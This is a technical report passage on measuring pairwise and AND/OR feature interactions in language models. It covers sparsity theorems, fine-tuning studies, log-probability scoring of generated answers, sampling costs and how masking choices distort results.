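OR(i, j) = h(i) + h(j) − h(i, j) − h(none)

Keeping only i triggers OR(i) and OR(i, j), and adding these two to h(none) gives h(i). Keeping both features triggers all three OR terms, and adding them to h(none) gives h(i, j). Since f = g + h, adding the two parts gives f for every kept set.

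The theorem holds exactly for any scores, even if an analyst assigned random numbers to the 1,024 kept sets of ten features. It therefore does not show that a model reasons by AND and OR rules. Evidence for that has to come from the empirical claims that few of the interactions are large and that the same ones recur across inputs and models.

### When sparsity is guaranteed

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that AND interactions are sparse under three conditions. (An earlier version of the paper had "Symbolic Concepts" in its title.)

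1. No interaction involves more than M features, where M is smaller than n.
2. The average score over kept sets of the same size never falls as the size increases.
3. The average score does not collapse under masking. Measured from the fully masked text, the average with m′ features kept is at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the average with m kept, for some constant p.

If p is 1.5, for example, keeping half of the words must preserve at least 35% of the gain in score on average. The number of interactions of each order above a threshold τ then grows at most like

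n^(p + δ) / (τ × |η|)

Here δ is a correction that the theorem also bounds, and η is the share of the interactions' total strength that remains after positive and negative effects cancel.

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models and 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. The features were ten words from each sentence. The models predicted the next word, and the output score was the log-odds of the target word. An interaction counted as large if its size was more than 5% of the strongest interaction's.

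| Model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Average number of large AND interactions, out of 1,024 | Average upper bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

The measured counts are good evidence of sparsity on these inputs. The theorem is weaker evidence, since its bound allows between 18% and 29% of all interactions to be large. Its first condition also rules out little in this test, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9, which excludes only the single interaction among all ten words.

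Language models probably meet the second condition less often than the table suggests. Before counting, Ren and colleagues discarded sentences whose full text did not score far enough above the fully masked text. This removed sentences that violate the condition because their score falls when the words are restored. The sentences that passed the filter but violated the condition had more large interactions, from 43 for OPT-1.3B to 80 for LLaMA-7B. Their interactions were still sparse, so the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary.

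The third condition held with p between about 0.9 and 1.5. It fails when a question needs four documents, because the score stays at zero with only three of them. Ren and colleagues list other exceptions, including a large OR rule, the task of deciding whether a count is odd or even, and random noise in the output. The best reason to extract both types of rule is that long prompts often repeat facts, so OR rules are unlikely to be rare.

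A more serious weakness of the theorem is that its bound becomes too large to be useful when positive and negative interactions of the same order nearly cancel, because η then approaches zero. The fine-tuning study below shows that such cancellation is common among the larger interactions of real language models.

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning Over-Fitted Features* (2024) gives an empirical growth rate of n^κ/τ for the number of large interactions among n features, with κ between 0.9 and 1.2. At that rate, an input with ten times as many features would have about 8 to 16 times as many large interactions, though nobody can check this exactly for a 100-word text.

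### Rules shared by two BERT models

Recurrence is a more demanding test than sparsity. Shen and colleagues found that patterns usually transferred between similar sentences. Ren and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that patterns should transfer, because if every input triggered different ones, the network would have to encode an enormous number of them. But a language model with billions of parameters may well encode that many, so the argument needs supporting data.

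Chen and colleagues looked for interactions that recur across models. They fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then extracted interactions for 200 sentences, using at most ten tokens in each as features. The output score was the log-odds of the correct label.

They extracted the interactions twice from the same model and sentence, changing only the random starting values of γ. They then compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type.

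| Model | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

With ten features, two random lists of 100 sets out of 1,024 would overlap by about 10%, so the AND interactions of BERT-base agreed hardly more often than by chance. Chen and colleagues attribute this to different local minima, but the quantity being minimised is convex in γ, so every local minimum is also a global one. The lists must differ because several solutions are tied or nearly tied, as with the two independent words, or because the optimiser stopped early. Either way, a single list from this procedure is poor evidence of which rules a model uses.

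Chen and colleagues solve this by extracting interactions from both models together. For each set of features, the main penalty applies only to the larger of the two models' interactions. If BERT-large has a strong rule for a set, giving BERT-base a rule of the same size adds little to the total penalty. In one example sentence, the two models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions under this method, compared with 16 under separate extraction.

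The increase from 16 to 25 is weak evidence about the models, because the new penalty rewards agreement. The 16 shared without that reward are better evidence that the models have something in common, since two random lists of 50 from the 2,048 possible interactions would share about one. Interactions among few features were also more likely to be shared. Chen and colleagues found more agreement between LLaMA and Aquila-7B than between the BERT models, and suggest that larger models come closer to the true patterns of language. That may be the reason, but heavily overlapping training data would also produce agreement.

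### What fine-tuning changes

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to study why supervised fine-tuning (further training on example prompts and answers) sometimes improves a language model and sometimes makes it worse.

They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models (3B and 7B), Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. They also trained the two Qwen models on legal questions and Gemma-3-4B on general instructions. At intervals during training, they extracted interactions among a small selection of words, using the log-odds of the answer's first token as the output score. They sorted the interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, preserved or introduced.

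Two measures describe the quality of each group. The first is the share of the group's total strength that comes from interactions also found, with the same sign, in a different model fine-tuned on the same data. The second is the share of strength that remains after positive and negative effects cancel. Both were close to zero for the removed interactions, which mostly involved many words. The preserved interactions mostly involved few words, and in most cases more than half of their strength was shared with the other model.

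Nearly all the removal happened in about the first 1,000 training steps, when few new interactions emerged. Many emerged later, most of them large sets with cancelling effects, as the gap between training and test loss widened. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, then begins to overfit, and that interactions could indicate when to stop.

Some of this pattern could come from the measurement. If the output scores have independent errors, the error of an interaction grows with the number of words in it, and for ten words it is typically 32 times that of a single score. Noisy estimates would produce interactions that involve many words, cancel out and do not appear in another model. The unstable γ split could also make interactions seem to disappear and emerge. But instability alone should produce as many new interactions as it removes, from the start. Most new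 ones appeared only after a long delay, which suggests that the models really changed.

The practical conclusion is weaker. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps on GoEmotions is about one pass through the data, and the models trained for 30. Overfitting after the first pass is unsurprising, and developers can already detect it from the test loss. Zhang and colleagues also say a small number of examples is enough to remove the noise, but 1,000 steps process 64,000 examples.

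### Why these studies use about ten words

Exact extraction requires a query for every subset of words kept in the input, so each additional word doubles the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues report 30 to 50 seconds per input, and point to SPEX and ProxySPEX for longer texts.

To keep n small, these studies choose about ten words and leave the others in place. Zhang and colleagues say that fewer than ten salient pieces of text are often enough to capture a language model's inference patterns. Chen and colleagues instead used all 15 tokens of short reviews as features when testing BERT-base, and found that the large interactions still fitted the outputs for all 32,768 choices of which tokens to keep. This is evidence of sparse interactions in a sentiment classifier, but the test did not cover long prompts.

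Leaving the unselected words in place changes what the coefficients mean. If "impress" is part of the fixed background in the worked example, the AND interaction of "never" and "fails" is 5 instead of 2. A study with ten selected words can therefore report a pair when the model's response depends on three or more words, which matters for any claim that reliable patterns involve few words.

Selection can also leave out the interaction of interest. If a sentence has 20 eligible words, a random choice of ten includes both words in a given pair only 24% of the time. Ren and colleagues also excluded every word on the stop-word list of NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. The standard English list includes "not", "no" and "very", so their selection rules out the interaction in "not bad".

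## Scoring generated text, one output token at a time

Most studies of AND and OR rules scored a single word or label. A chatbot's answer can run to hundreds of tokens, but the formulas for pairwise interactions still need one number for each masked prompt. Comparing answers is awkward because the model may respond to a masked prompt with a text of a different length on a different subject. The usual solution is to keep the model's answer to the full prompt and measure how likely the model is to produce it from each masked prompt.

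### Holding the original answer fixed

The analyst runs the full prompt once and stores the answer. For each masked prompt, the model then receives the kept features followed by the stored answer, and assigns a probability to every answer token given the text before it. The output score is the sum of the logarithms:

f(S) = sum over output tokens t of log p(yₜ | S, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the sum of their logarithms is the log-probability of the whole answer. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds this sum into Captum, an open-source explanation library, to score any answer the user supplies. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum. The scoring step doesn't choose words at random, so it avoids sampling noise.

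Because the score is a sum, its second difference is also a sum. Each output token has its own table of prompt-token pairs, and adding the tables gives the interactions for the whole answer. Take the prompt that asks whether a recipe with honey butter suits a vegan guest, and suppose that the answer begins "No, honey". With invented log-probabilities, and with the comma left out for simplicity, the scores might be:

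| Features kept | "No" | "honey" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vegan" and "honey butter" | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| "vegan" only | −1.2 | −6.0 | −7.2 |
| "honey butter" only | −1.5 | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| neither | −1.6 | −6.5 | −8.1 |
| Interaction | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

Nearly all of the interaction comes from "No", because the model needs both facts to reject the recipe. The word "honey" depends mostly on "honey butter" alone. Masking that phrase in the full prompt lowers the log-probability of "honey" by 5.5 and of "No" by only 1.1, so a single-feature score for the whole answer would mainly measure whether the model copies a word.

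Making a separate table for each answer token takes no extra queries if each call returns the probabilities of all of them. With 100 prompt features and a 50-token answer, a leave-two-out test takes 5,051 queries, which are enough to fill 50 tables of 4,950 pairs each.

Adding the tables can hide effects that cancel. Miglani and colleagues examined the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" with a fixed continuation about golf, hiking and cooking. The Shapley values of "Palm Coast" were +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These sum to −0.07, so the city would seem hardly to matter if the three hobbies were scored together. Interactions can cancel across output tokens in the same way. Miglani and colleagues describe the Shapley values as effects on probability, but a probability cannot change by more than 1, so they are probably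 effects on log-probability, Captum's standard score.

Which prompt words matter also depends on which output the analyst scores. Admoni and colleagues had Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers, and they scored the question's tokens once for the answer and once for the explanation. For the 8B model on one dataset, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a gradient-based method. Estimation error must account for some of the disagreement, since LIME used 500 masked prompts per text. But the low correlations are still a good reason to check individual output tokens before interpreting a total across them.

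An analyst can also score only part of the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) includes a question about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model's first sentence repeats the question and adds "21 yards". Scoring only "21", with the preceding text of the answer kept as context, isolates the part that required the match report.

Fixed-answer scoring measures the probability of exact words, which is a drawback when several wordings mean the same thing. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". If masking a polite phrase in the prompt makes the second wording more likely, the score of the first can fall sharply even though the medical advice is the same.

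### Three meanings of "input–output interaction"

Writers use this phrase for three quantities that need different measurements.

The simplest quantity is the effect of one prompt token on one output token, such as that of "Palm Coast" on "golf". It is the difference between the output token's scores with and without the prompt token. This report calls this a single-feature score because only one feature changes. A heat map with prompt words along one side and answer words along the other usually shows this quantity.

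A pairwise interaction on one output token, such as the +1.0 for "vegan" and "honey butter" at the word "No", involves two prompt tokens and four scores. The full set of these values has three dimensions, two for the prompt tokens and one for the output token, so a single heat map can't show it.

The remaining quantity is the interaction of a prompt token with an earlier output token on a later one. To measure it, the analyst has to mask part of the answer as well as part of the prompt. Suppose the answer continues "No, honey is an animal product", and the log-probability of "animal" is:

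| Kept | Log-probability of "animal" |
|---|---|
| "honey butter" in the prompt and "honey" in the answer | −0.3 |
| "honey butter" in the prompt only | −0.6 |
| "honey" in the answer only | −0.4 |
| neither | −5.0 |

The interaction is −0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 5.0 = −4.3, which indicates strong redundancy. The model can get the fact from either place. If the analyst masks only the prompt, the log-probability of "animal" falls by just 0.1, so "honey butter" seems almost irrelevant to it.

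This is a general weakness of holding the answer fixed. Once a fact from the prompt appears in the answer, the model can predict the words that follow without the prompt, so the early tokens of an answer tend to depend most strongly on the prompt. The total still correctly describes the whole answer's probability. It is misleading only if one reads the later tables as evidence that the prompt did not influence the later words.

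Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they respond. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' thought attribution method measures how removing sentences of that reasoning changes the probability of the final response. It gives each sentence a score but does not measure interactions. Measuring the interaction between a prompt sentence and a reasoning sentence would take the same four scores as the honey example. Unlike tables for prompt pairs, tables made by masking earlier answer tokens do not add up to an interaction on the whole answer's log-probability, because the scores no longer multiply to the probability of any actual answer.

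Intermediate reasoning also makes the original answer harder to score. The true probability of an answer after masking is

p(answer | S) = sum over all possible reasoning texts r of p(r | S) × p(answer | S, r)

This sum is infeasible to compute because there are too many possible reasoning texts. Keeping the original reasoning makes the score easy to compute, but that reasoning may repeat the masked facts and so largely undo the masking. Sampling new reasoning for each masked prompt avoids this problem but brings back the random variation that fixing the answer had removed.

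### How the scale changes an interaction

Log-probability is one of several scales in use, and whether two tokens interact can depend on the scale. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, the log-odds of "yes" are −4 with both tokens masked, and each token adds 2 whether or not the other is present. The tokens then do not interact in log-odds, but they do in log-probability.

| Tokens kept | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
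|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.018 | −4.018 |
| either one alone | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| both | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| Interaction | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |

The same four prompts show no interaction in log-odds, synergy in probability and redundancy in log-probability, and all three results are correct. As the log-odds increase, the probability rises faster and faster between 0.018 and 0.5, so the second token adds more to it than the first. The log-probability rises more and more slowly as it approaches its upper limit of zero, so the second token adds less to it than the first.

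If the log-odds start at 0 instead of −4, the interaction is still 0 in log-odds and −0.46 in log-probability, but it becomes −0.28 in probability. An instruction elsewhere in the prompt that makes "yes" more likely could therefore reverse the sign of the pair's probability interaction, even if the two tokens' effects on the log-odds don't change.

In log-odds and in probability, the interaction for "no" is the interaction for "yes" with the sign reversed. In log-probability, the interaction is −0.46 for both answers. For "yes" this means redundancy, because both tokens raise the score. For "no" it means synergy, because either token alone lowers the log-probability by about 0.11, but the two together lower it by about 0.67. The same two tokens seem redundant as support for "yes" and synergistic as evidence against "no" because of the curvature of the logarithm.

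Published studies use all three scales. Ren and colleagues use log-odds, as do Zhang and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues use a logit for GPT-4o mini. *AttriBoT*, Miglani and colleagues, and Admoni and colleagues use log-probabilities, while Jiang's share of correct answers is on the probability scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their surrogate to the probability of the response but measure the effect of removing the top-ranked sources as a drop in log-probability. To compare interactions across these studies, a reader should first convert the four scores behind each interaction to a common scale, which is possible only if the researchers published those scores.

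For a long answer, the choice is effectively between two scales, because the log-odds and log-probability of the whole answer are nearly identical when its probability is low. For example, an answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 0.005, and its log-odds and log-probability differ by about 0.005. Adding up the log-odds of the separate tokens does not give the log-odds of the answer.

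Log-probability is the practical choice for tracing an interaction to particular output tokens, because it is the only scale on which the tables for individual tokens sum to the table for the whole output. However, a fall from one in a million to one in a billion changes log-probability as much as a fall from certainty to one in a thousand. Probability suits questions about what users will see, such as how often two documents together change the advice. For a single yes-or-no answer, log-odds is useful because it treats both answers alike and has no ceiling. An interaction that has the same sign on all three scales is much safer to report than one whose sign changes, and checking this needs no new queries.

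### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

Fixed-answer scoring requires the model's probabilities for text it did not just generate. Anyone running an open model can compute these, but commercial services provide less access to them. The results above for generated answers mostly come from small open models such as Llama.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, describes log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates. A developer can also request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The page lists no parameter for scoring a supplied answer. One parameter accepts expected text, but it is meant to speed up a reply that matches that text.

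In late 2026, the newest models were more restrictive. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before it replies. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them if developers turn reasoning off. An analyst who needs probabilities must therefore use the less capable models in the family with reasoning off, a setting that many users will not have chosen.

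Anthropic's Claude models are even harder to score. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the corresponding field empty. The evidence for Google's Gemini is old and weak. In the developer-forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 2.0 Flash reports an error saying that the model didn't support log-probabilities. This doesn't establish whether later models support them.

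When log-probabilities are available, one-token answers are the easiest to score. The analyst phrases the question so that the model must reply "true" or "false", then looks for the original word among the 20 listed tokens. If the word is missing, its probability must be below 5%, but it could be 1% or one in a billion, which are very far apart on a log scale. The word is most likely to be missing for the masked prompts that reduce its probability most.

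For longer answers, the analyst can recover the probability of the original answer only up to the point where the new reply departs from it. Suppose the original reply began "No, honey" and the masked prompt produces "Yes, the recipe". The list of token probabilities at the first position may include "No", but every later list depends on the reply having begun with "Yes", so none of them shows how likely "honey" would have been after "No".

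Even the list of alternatives may be unavailable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. They received the log-probability of the generated token, but requesting two or more alternatives often caused a server error. These were informal tests of older models, and one user later found that the error had disappeared on GPT-5.4. It is still worth testing the exact combination of model and settings before running thousands of queries.

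### When only text comes back

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) reserves "black box" for models that return only text and calls those that also return log-probabilities "gray boxes". With text alone, the analyst needs a substitute for the probability of the original answer.

Repeated sampling is the most direct method. The analyst sends the same masked prompt many times and records the share of replies that have a chosen property, such as stating that the recipe is unsuitable. This share estimates a probability, so everything above about the probability scale applies. Classifying replies by property also solves the problem of equivalent wordings, if a person or a program can judge the property reliably.

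A second approach scores replies by their similarity to the original answer. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the output score is the average similarity between the replies' embeddings and the original's. This approach doesn't require defining a property in advance, but the score changes with tone, length and topic as well as the content of interest, and two opposite answers about the same recipe can have very similar embeddings.

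Other methods compare whole distributions of replies. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* replaces a prompt token with words of similar meaning and samples many replies to the original and altered prompts. It computes the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between replies to the two prompts, minus the average distance within each set. A significance test shows whether the change exceeds the model's ordinary variation. In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) fit a linear surrogate to a Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other. They tested the method on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, all much older than the commercial models described above.

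Both methods score single tokens, and extending them to pairs is harder than it looks, because a distance records how far the output moved but not where it went. Suppose that masking either of two tokens moves the average reply by one unit in embedding space, and masking both moves it by the sum of the two movements. The effects add exactly, so the interaction should be zero. With everything else kept, the second difference of the distances is:

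| Directions of the two movements | Distance with both masked | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 2 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0 |
| at right angles | 1.41 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1.41 = −0.59 |
| opposite | 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 |

Only the first row gives the expected zero. Squaring the distances corrects the second row but changes the first to +2. A sampled share avoids this problem, and so does average similarity to one fixed text if it is a dot product of embeddings, because each adds up a fixed quantity over the replies.

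Finite samples also inflate distances. With 20 replies to each of two prompts, the energy distance averages about a tenth of the typical distance between two replies, even if the prompts have identical effects. If the analyst sets the full prompt's score to zero, the second difference subtracts this excess twice and adds it once, which produces a spurious negative interaction. The analyst can correct this by drawing a second batch of replies to the full prompt and using its distance from the first batch as the full prompt's score. All four scores then contain roughly the same excess, which cancels.

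Rezaee and colleagues avoid querying the model for each explanation. They train a separate network on examples of a model's prompts and responses to give low scores (energies) to genuine pairs and higher ones to mismatched pairs. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a given response sentence. They call this observational attribution, as opposed to causal modelling. The distinction matters for interactions because two prompt sentences may both fit a response by sharing its topic, whether or not the model needed them together. The method's final output is also a yes-or-no selection of sentences, from which one cannot calculate a second difference.

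### The cost of sampling noise

Sampled replies make each of the four scores uncertain. If one reply's score has variance s², the average of m independent replies has variance s²/m. The second difference adds and subtracts four independent averages, and the variances add whatever the signs:

variance of the interaction = 4s²/m

For a yes-or-no answer near 50%, s² is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the interaction estimate has a variance of 1/m and a standard error of 1/√m. For an interaction of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.05, which requires m = 400 replies to each of four prompts, or 1,600 replies for one pair of features. A single-feature effect of the same size needs 200 replies to each of two prompts, or 400 in total, a quarter as many.

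Even 1,600 replies may be too few, because if the true interaction is exactly 0.1, the estimate will fall below two standard errors about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 800 replies per prompt, or 3,200 in total. If log-probabilities are available for a one-word answer, four queries, one per prompt, would give the same probabilities without sampling noise.

Testing every pair this way is impractical, because a leave-two-out test of 100 features takes just over two million replies at 400 replies per prompt.

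Spreading the replies over many masks is far cheaper. When coin flips decide which features to keep, one sample serves the Banzhaf interactions of all pairs. With 1,600 such masks, one reply for each, and a score of +½ for "yes" and −½ for "no", the standard error for each pair is at most

4 × √(0.25 / 1,600) = 0.05

This bound includes the variation between masks, so 1,600 replies, the number used to test one pair in one context, are enough to estimate all 4,950 Banzhaf interactions with the same precision. However, Banzhaf interactions describe prompts with about half the features missing.

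Sampling also restricts the choice of scale. In the example with log-odds of −4, −2 and 0, 400 replies per prompt give a standard error of about 0.035 for the interaction in probability, so the value of +0.28 is clearly distinguishable from zero. In log-odds the standard error is about 0.45, largely because the prompt with both tokens masked yields only about seven "yes" replies in 400, and a few more or fewer change its log-odds considerably. If it yields none, the log-odds are undefined. The analyst would need many more replies to confirm that these tokens have purely additive effects in log-odds.

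OpenAI's *Create chat completion* allows up to 128 replies per request, so collecting 400 replies takes four requests, though the company charges for every generated token. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface returns one reply per request, so one pair takes 1,600 requests. It also rejects temperatures below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, so the analyst cannot lower the temperature to reduce variation. OpenAI likewise tells developers to omit the temperature setting when a GPT-6 model reasons.

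Reusing the same random numbers for all four prompts could cancel some of the errors, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers a dependable way to do it. OpenAI has deprecated its seed parameter, which never guaranteed identical results, and Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores it.

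## How the choice of mask changes the result

An analyst can mask a feature in several ways, and the choice can change the output score and therefore the interaction.

### Ways to remove a word

| Method | Positions of the other words | Grammar | Tokenisation | Possible through a text-only API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Later words move forward | Often broken; sometimes intact with a new meaning | Neighbouring pieces can join into new tokens | Yes |
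| Visible placeholder, such as an underscore | Nearly unchanged | Broken, with a visible gap | Neighbouring text may split differently | Yes |
| Mask, padding or unknown token | Unchanged if each token gets one substitute | Depends on how the model treats the substitute | Unchanged for the other words | Usually not |
| Blocked attention | Unchanged | Broken, with a hidden gap | Unchanged | No |
| Sampled replacement | Can shift if the new text is longer or shorter | Usually intact | The new text gets its own tokens | Yes, with a second model to supply the words |

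Blocking attention to a word leaves it in the input but prevents the model from using it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this instead of deletion, which changes token positions and requires retokenising the text. Liaw and colleagues apply the block in every attention head of every layer, so the model computes ordinary attention over the remaining tokens. If the block were partial, later words could still draw on the masked word and pass its content on. Even a complete block leaves a gap in the position numbers, which a model trained on unbroken text may never have encountered.

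Special tokens are also hard to use with only black-box access. Typing a mask token's name into a chatbot normally sends ordinary characters, not the token itself. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) replaces a word's embedding with a vector meant to represent "no information", which requires access to the model's embeddings.

For a closed commercial model, the realistic choices are deletion, a visible placeholder and replacement with other text.

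### Interactions created by damaged text

Deleting a token can turn one statement into another. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify rows of tables, gives the example of deleting the token "5" from "Age: 50", which leaves "Age: 0".

To see how this creates a false interaction, suppose the record also contains "Heart rate: 120" and the output score is the log-odds that a model rates the patient's case as urgent. The numbers are invented.

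| Kept | Masking deletes only "5" | Masking deletes the whole age field |
|---|---|---|
| age and heart rate | 4 | 4 |
| age only | 2 | 2 |
| heart rate only | 1 | 3 |
| neither | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +2 | 0 |

When the whole age field is missing, the heart rate adds 2 to the score, just as it does for the 50-year-old, so the two effects are additive. Deleting only the "5" changes the patient's age to 0, and 120 beats a minute is normal for a newborn, so the heart rate adds nothing. The resulting interaction of +2 correctly describes the model's response to these four texts, but not its response when the age is unknown.

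Masking can also lower a score just because the text looks odd. Suppose that every masked word costs c for this reason. In a test within the full text, the damage is 0 for the original, c for each text with one word masked and 2c for the text with both masked. The second difference cancels it exactly. But if the first mask does all the harm and the second adds none, the damage is c in all three masked texts, and every pair gets a spurious interaction of

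0 + c + c − c = +c

This shift preserves the ranking of pairs but can change the signs of their interactions. With c = 0.5, a true interaction of −0.3 would appear as +0.2. An analyst can check for the shift by testing pairs of words that should not interact.

Masked texts are often out of distribution, meaning unlike the texts the model was trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this is a problem because a model's response to unfamiliar input depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They reject the common objection that one cannot tell whether a score fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. For one trained model, they argue, the replacement plainly caused the fall.

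Their example is a BERT model fine-tuned to classify single words. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data, yet every explanation subtracts the score of that input. The problem also affects pairs, because the score of the fully masked text, f(none), is a term in every pair's Möbius coefficient. If an accident of training raises f(none) by 1, every pair's coefficient rises by 1.

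### The dispute over mask tokens

BERT learned to fill in masked words during training, so it has a mask token that it learned to treat as a missing word. Most chatbots are decoder-only models, which learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. They usually have no mask token, so researchers have to choose a substitute.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* claims that replacing a word with a mask token removes its meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts" and gives a clean baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim in the same words. Both note that token replacement is standard for text and that the alternatives add false signals, such as grey patches in an image.

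The claim is hard to accept given the tokens that the prompt-sensitivity study inserts. For Llama 2 and Mistral, the mask is the token for unknown text. For most of the Qwen models it also serves as the end-of-document marker, for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B it is a filler for visual input, and for one Llama-based model it is the marker that ends a speaker's turn. None of these tokens was designed to mark a missing word. An end-of-document marker in the middle of a question could even suggest that the words before it belong to a different text.

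The study also compares Qwen3 models of different sizes, so its mask changes between the 4B and 8B models and changes back at 32B. Some of the difference between those sizes could come from the mask. The Qwen2.5 models all use the same mask, and the larger ones are also less sensitive to prompt wording, so the study's conclusion about size does not depend on the Qwen3 results.

The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced the model's scores on masked inputs with little error. This shows that the model's responses to those inputs are simple, but it doesn't support the clean baseline, because a model can respond simply even to strange text.

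By contrast, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that an attribution is valid only if the model was trained on, or explicitly regularised for, the altered inputs that define it. A decoder-only model that never saw masked text fails this condition, whichever token the analyst inserts as the mask. Their argument relies on a definition and on earlier studies of out-of-distribution inputs. They also have an interest in the outcome, because their team at Guide Labs built a language model that meets the condition.

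The condition is a useful warning but too strict as a test. Language models can handle a great deal of text that wasn't in their training data, and ordinary web pages contain blanks, typos and redactions. A decoder-only model's training data probably contains more underscores in place of words than end-of-document markers in mid-sentence. The clean-baseline claim is weaker, because a standard method is not necessarily neutral.

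The analyst can also easily check whether the placeholder is neutral by inserting it at a few points in the text, without removing anything, and comparing the new scores with the original score. If the scores change, the placeholder has an effect of its own.

### Experiments that compare masks

Hase and colleagues give the clearest numbers, although they measured accuracy rather than interactions. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, removed those same tokens in five different ways, and measured how far accuracy fell.

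Blocked attention and the mask token performed best. For RoBERTa on sentence pairs, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 percentage points. For BERT on film reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. For RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention. Averaging over sampled replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

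These gaps show that how words are removed matters a great deal, even when the same words are removed. They are weaker evidence that sampled text is unfamiliar to the models, because a fluent replacement can lower accuracy by adding a false fact. The ranking may not apply to decoder-only models, since BERT and RoBERTa both learned a mask token during pretraining.

For interactions, the closest comparison is the artificial-language test, in which Archipelago's score depended on what replaced the masked symbols. A random ranking would score about 0.5 on this measure, according to *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, so two of the three replacements did worse than chance. The models were very small, with a single layer of 20 hidden units, but they were trained to perfect accuracy, so there is good reason to think they had learned the rule. However, success on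 such languages may not predict success on natural text, according to the same paper.

No published experiment appears to compare pairwise interactions under different masks in a current language model. The prompt-sensitivity study provides indirect evidence. It changed only the formatting around a question, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". When this changed the model's answer, about half of the large interactions among the question's words reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and approximate size. Most of the large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

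Masking usually changes a sentence more than changing a few capital letters does, so interactions probably depend on the mask as well. But some of these reversals may come from the split into AND and OR rules, because it can return different lists of rules for the same model and sentence.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* that interactions between words follow sentence structure more closely in BERT than in GPT-2, an early decoder-only model. They masked words in both models by replacing them with the padding token, which normally fills the unused part of an input, where the model ignores it. Part of the difference could therefore come from how each model responds to padding in the middle of a sentence.

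*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the same mask for every method, which makes a comparison fairer but does not show that the mask is a good one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tests explanations made of token pairs by replacing tokens with a mask token and recording the change in the prediction. A method that finds its pairs with the same mask token can score well on this test even if the pairs and the score both partly reflect the damage that masking does to the text.

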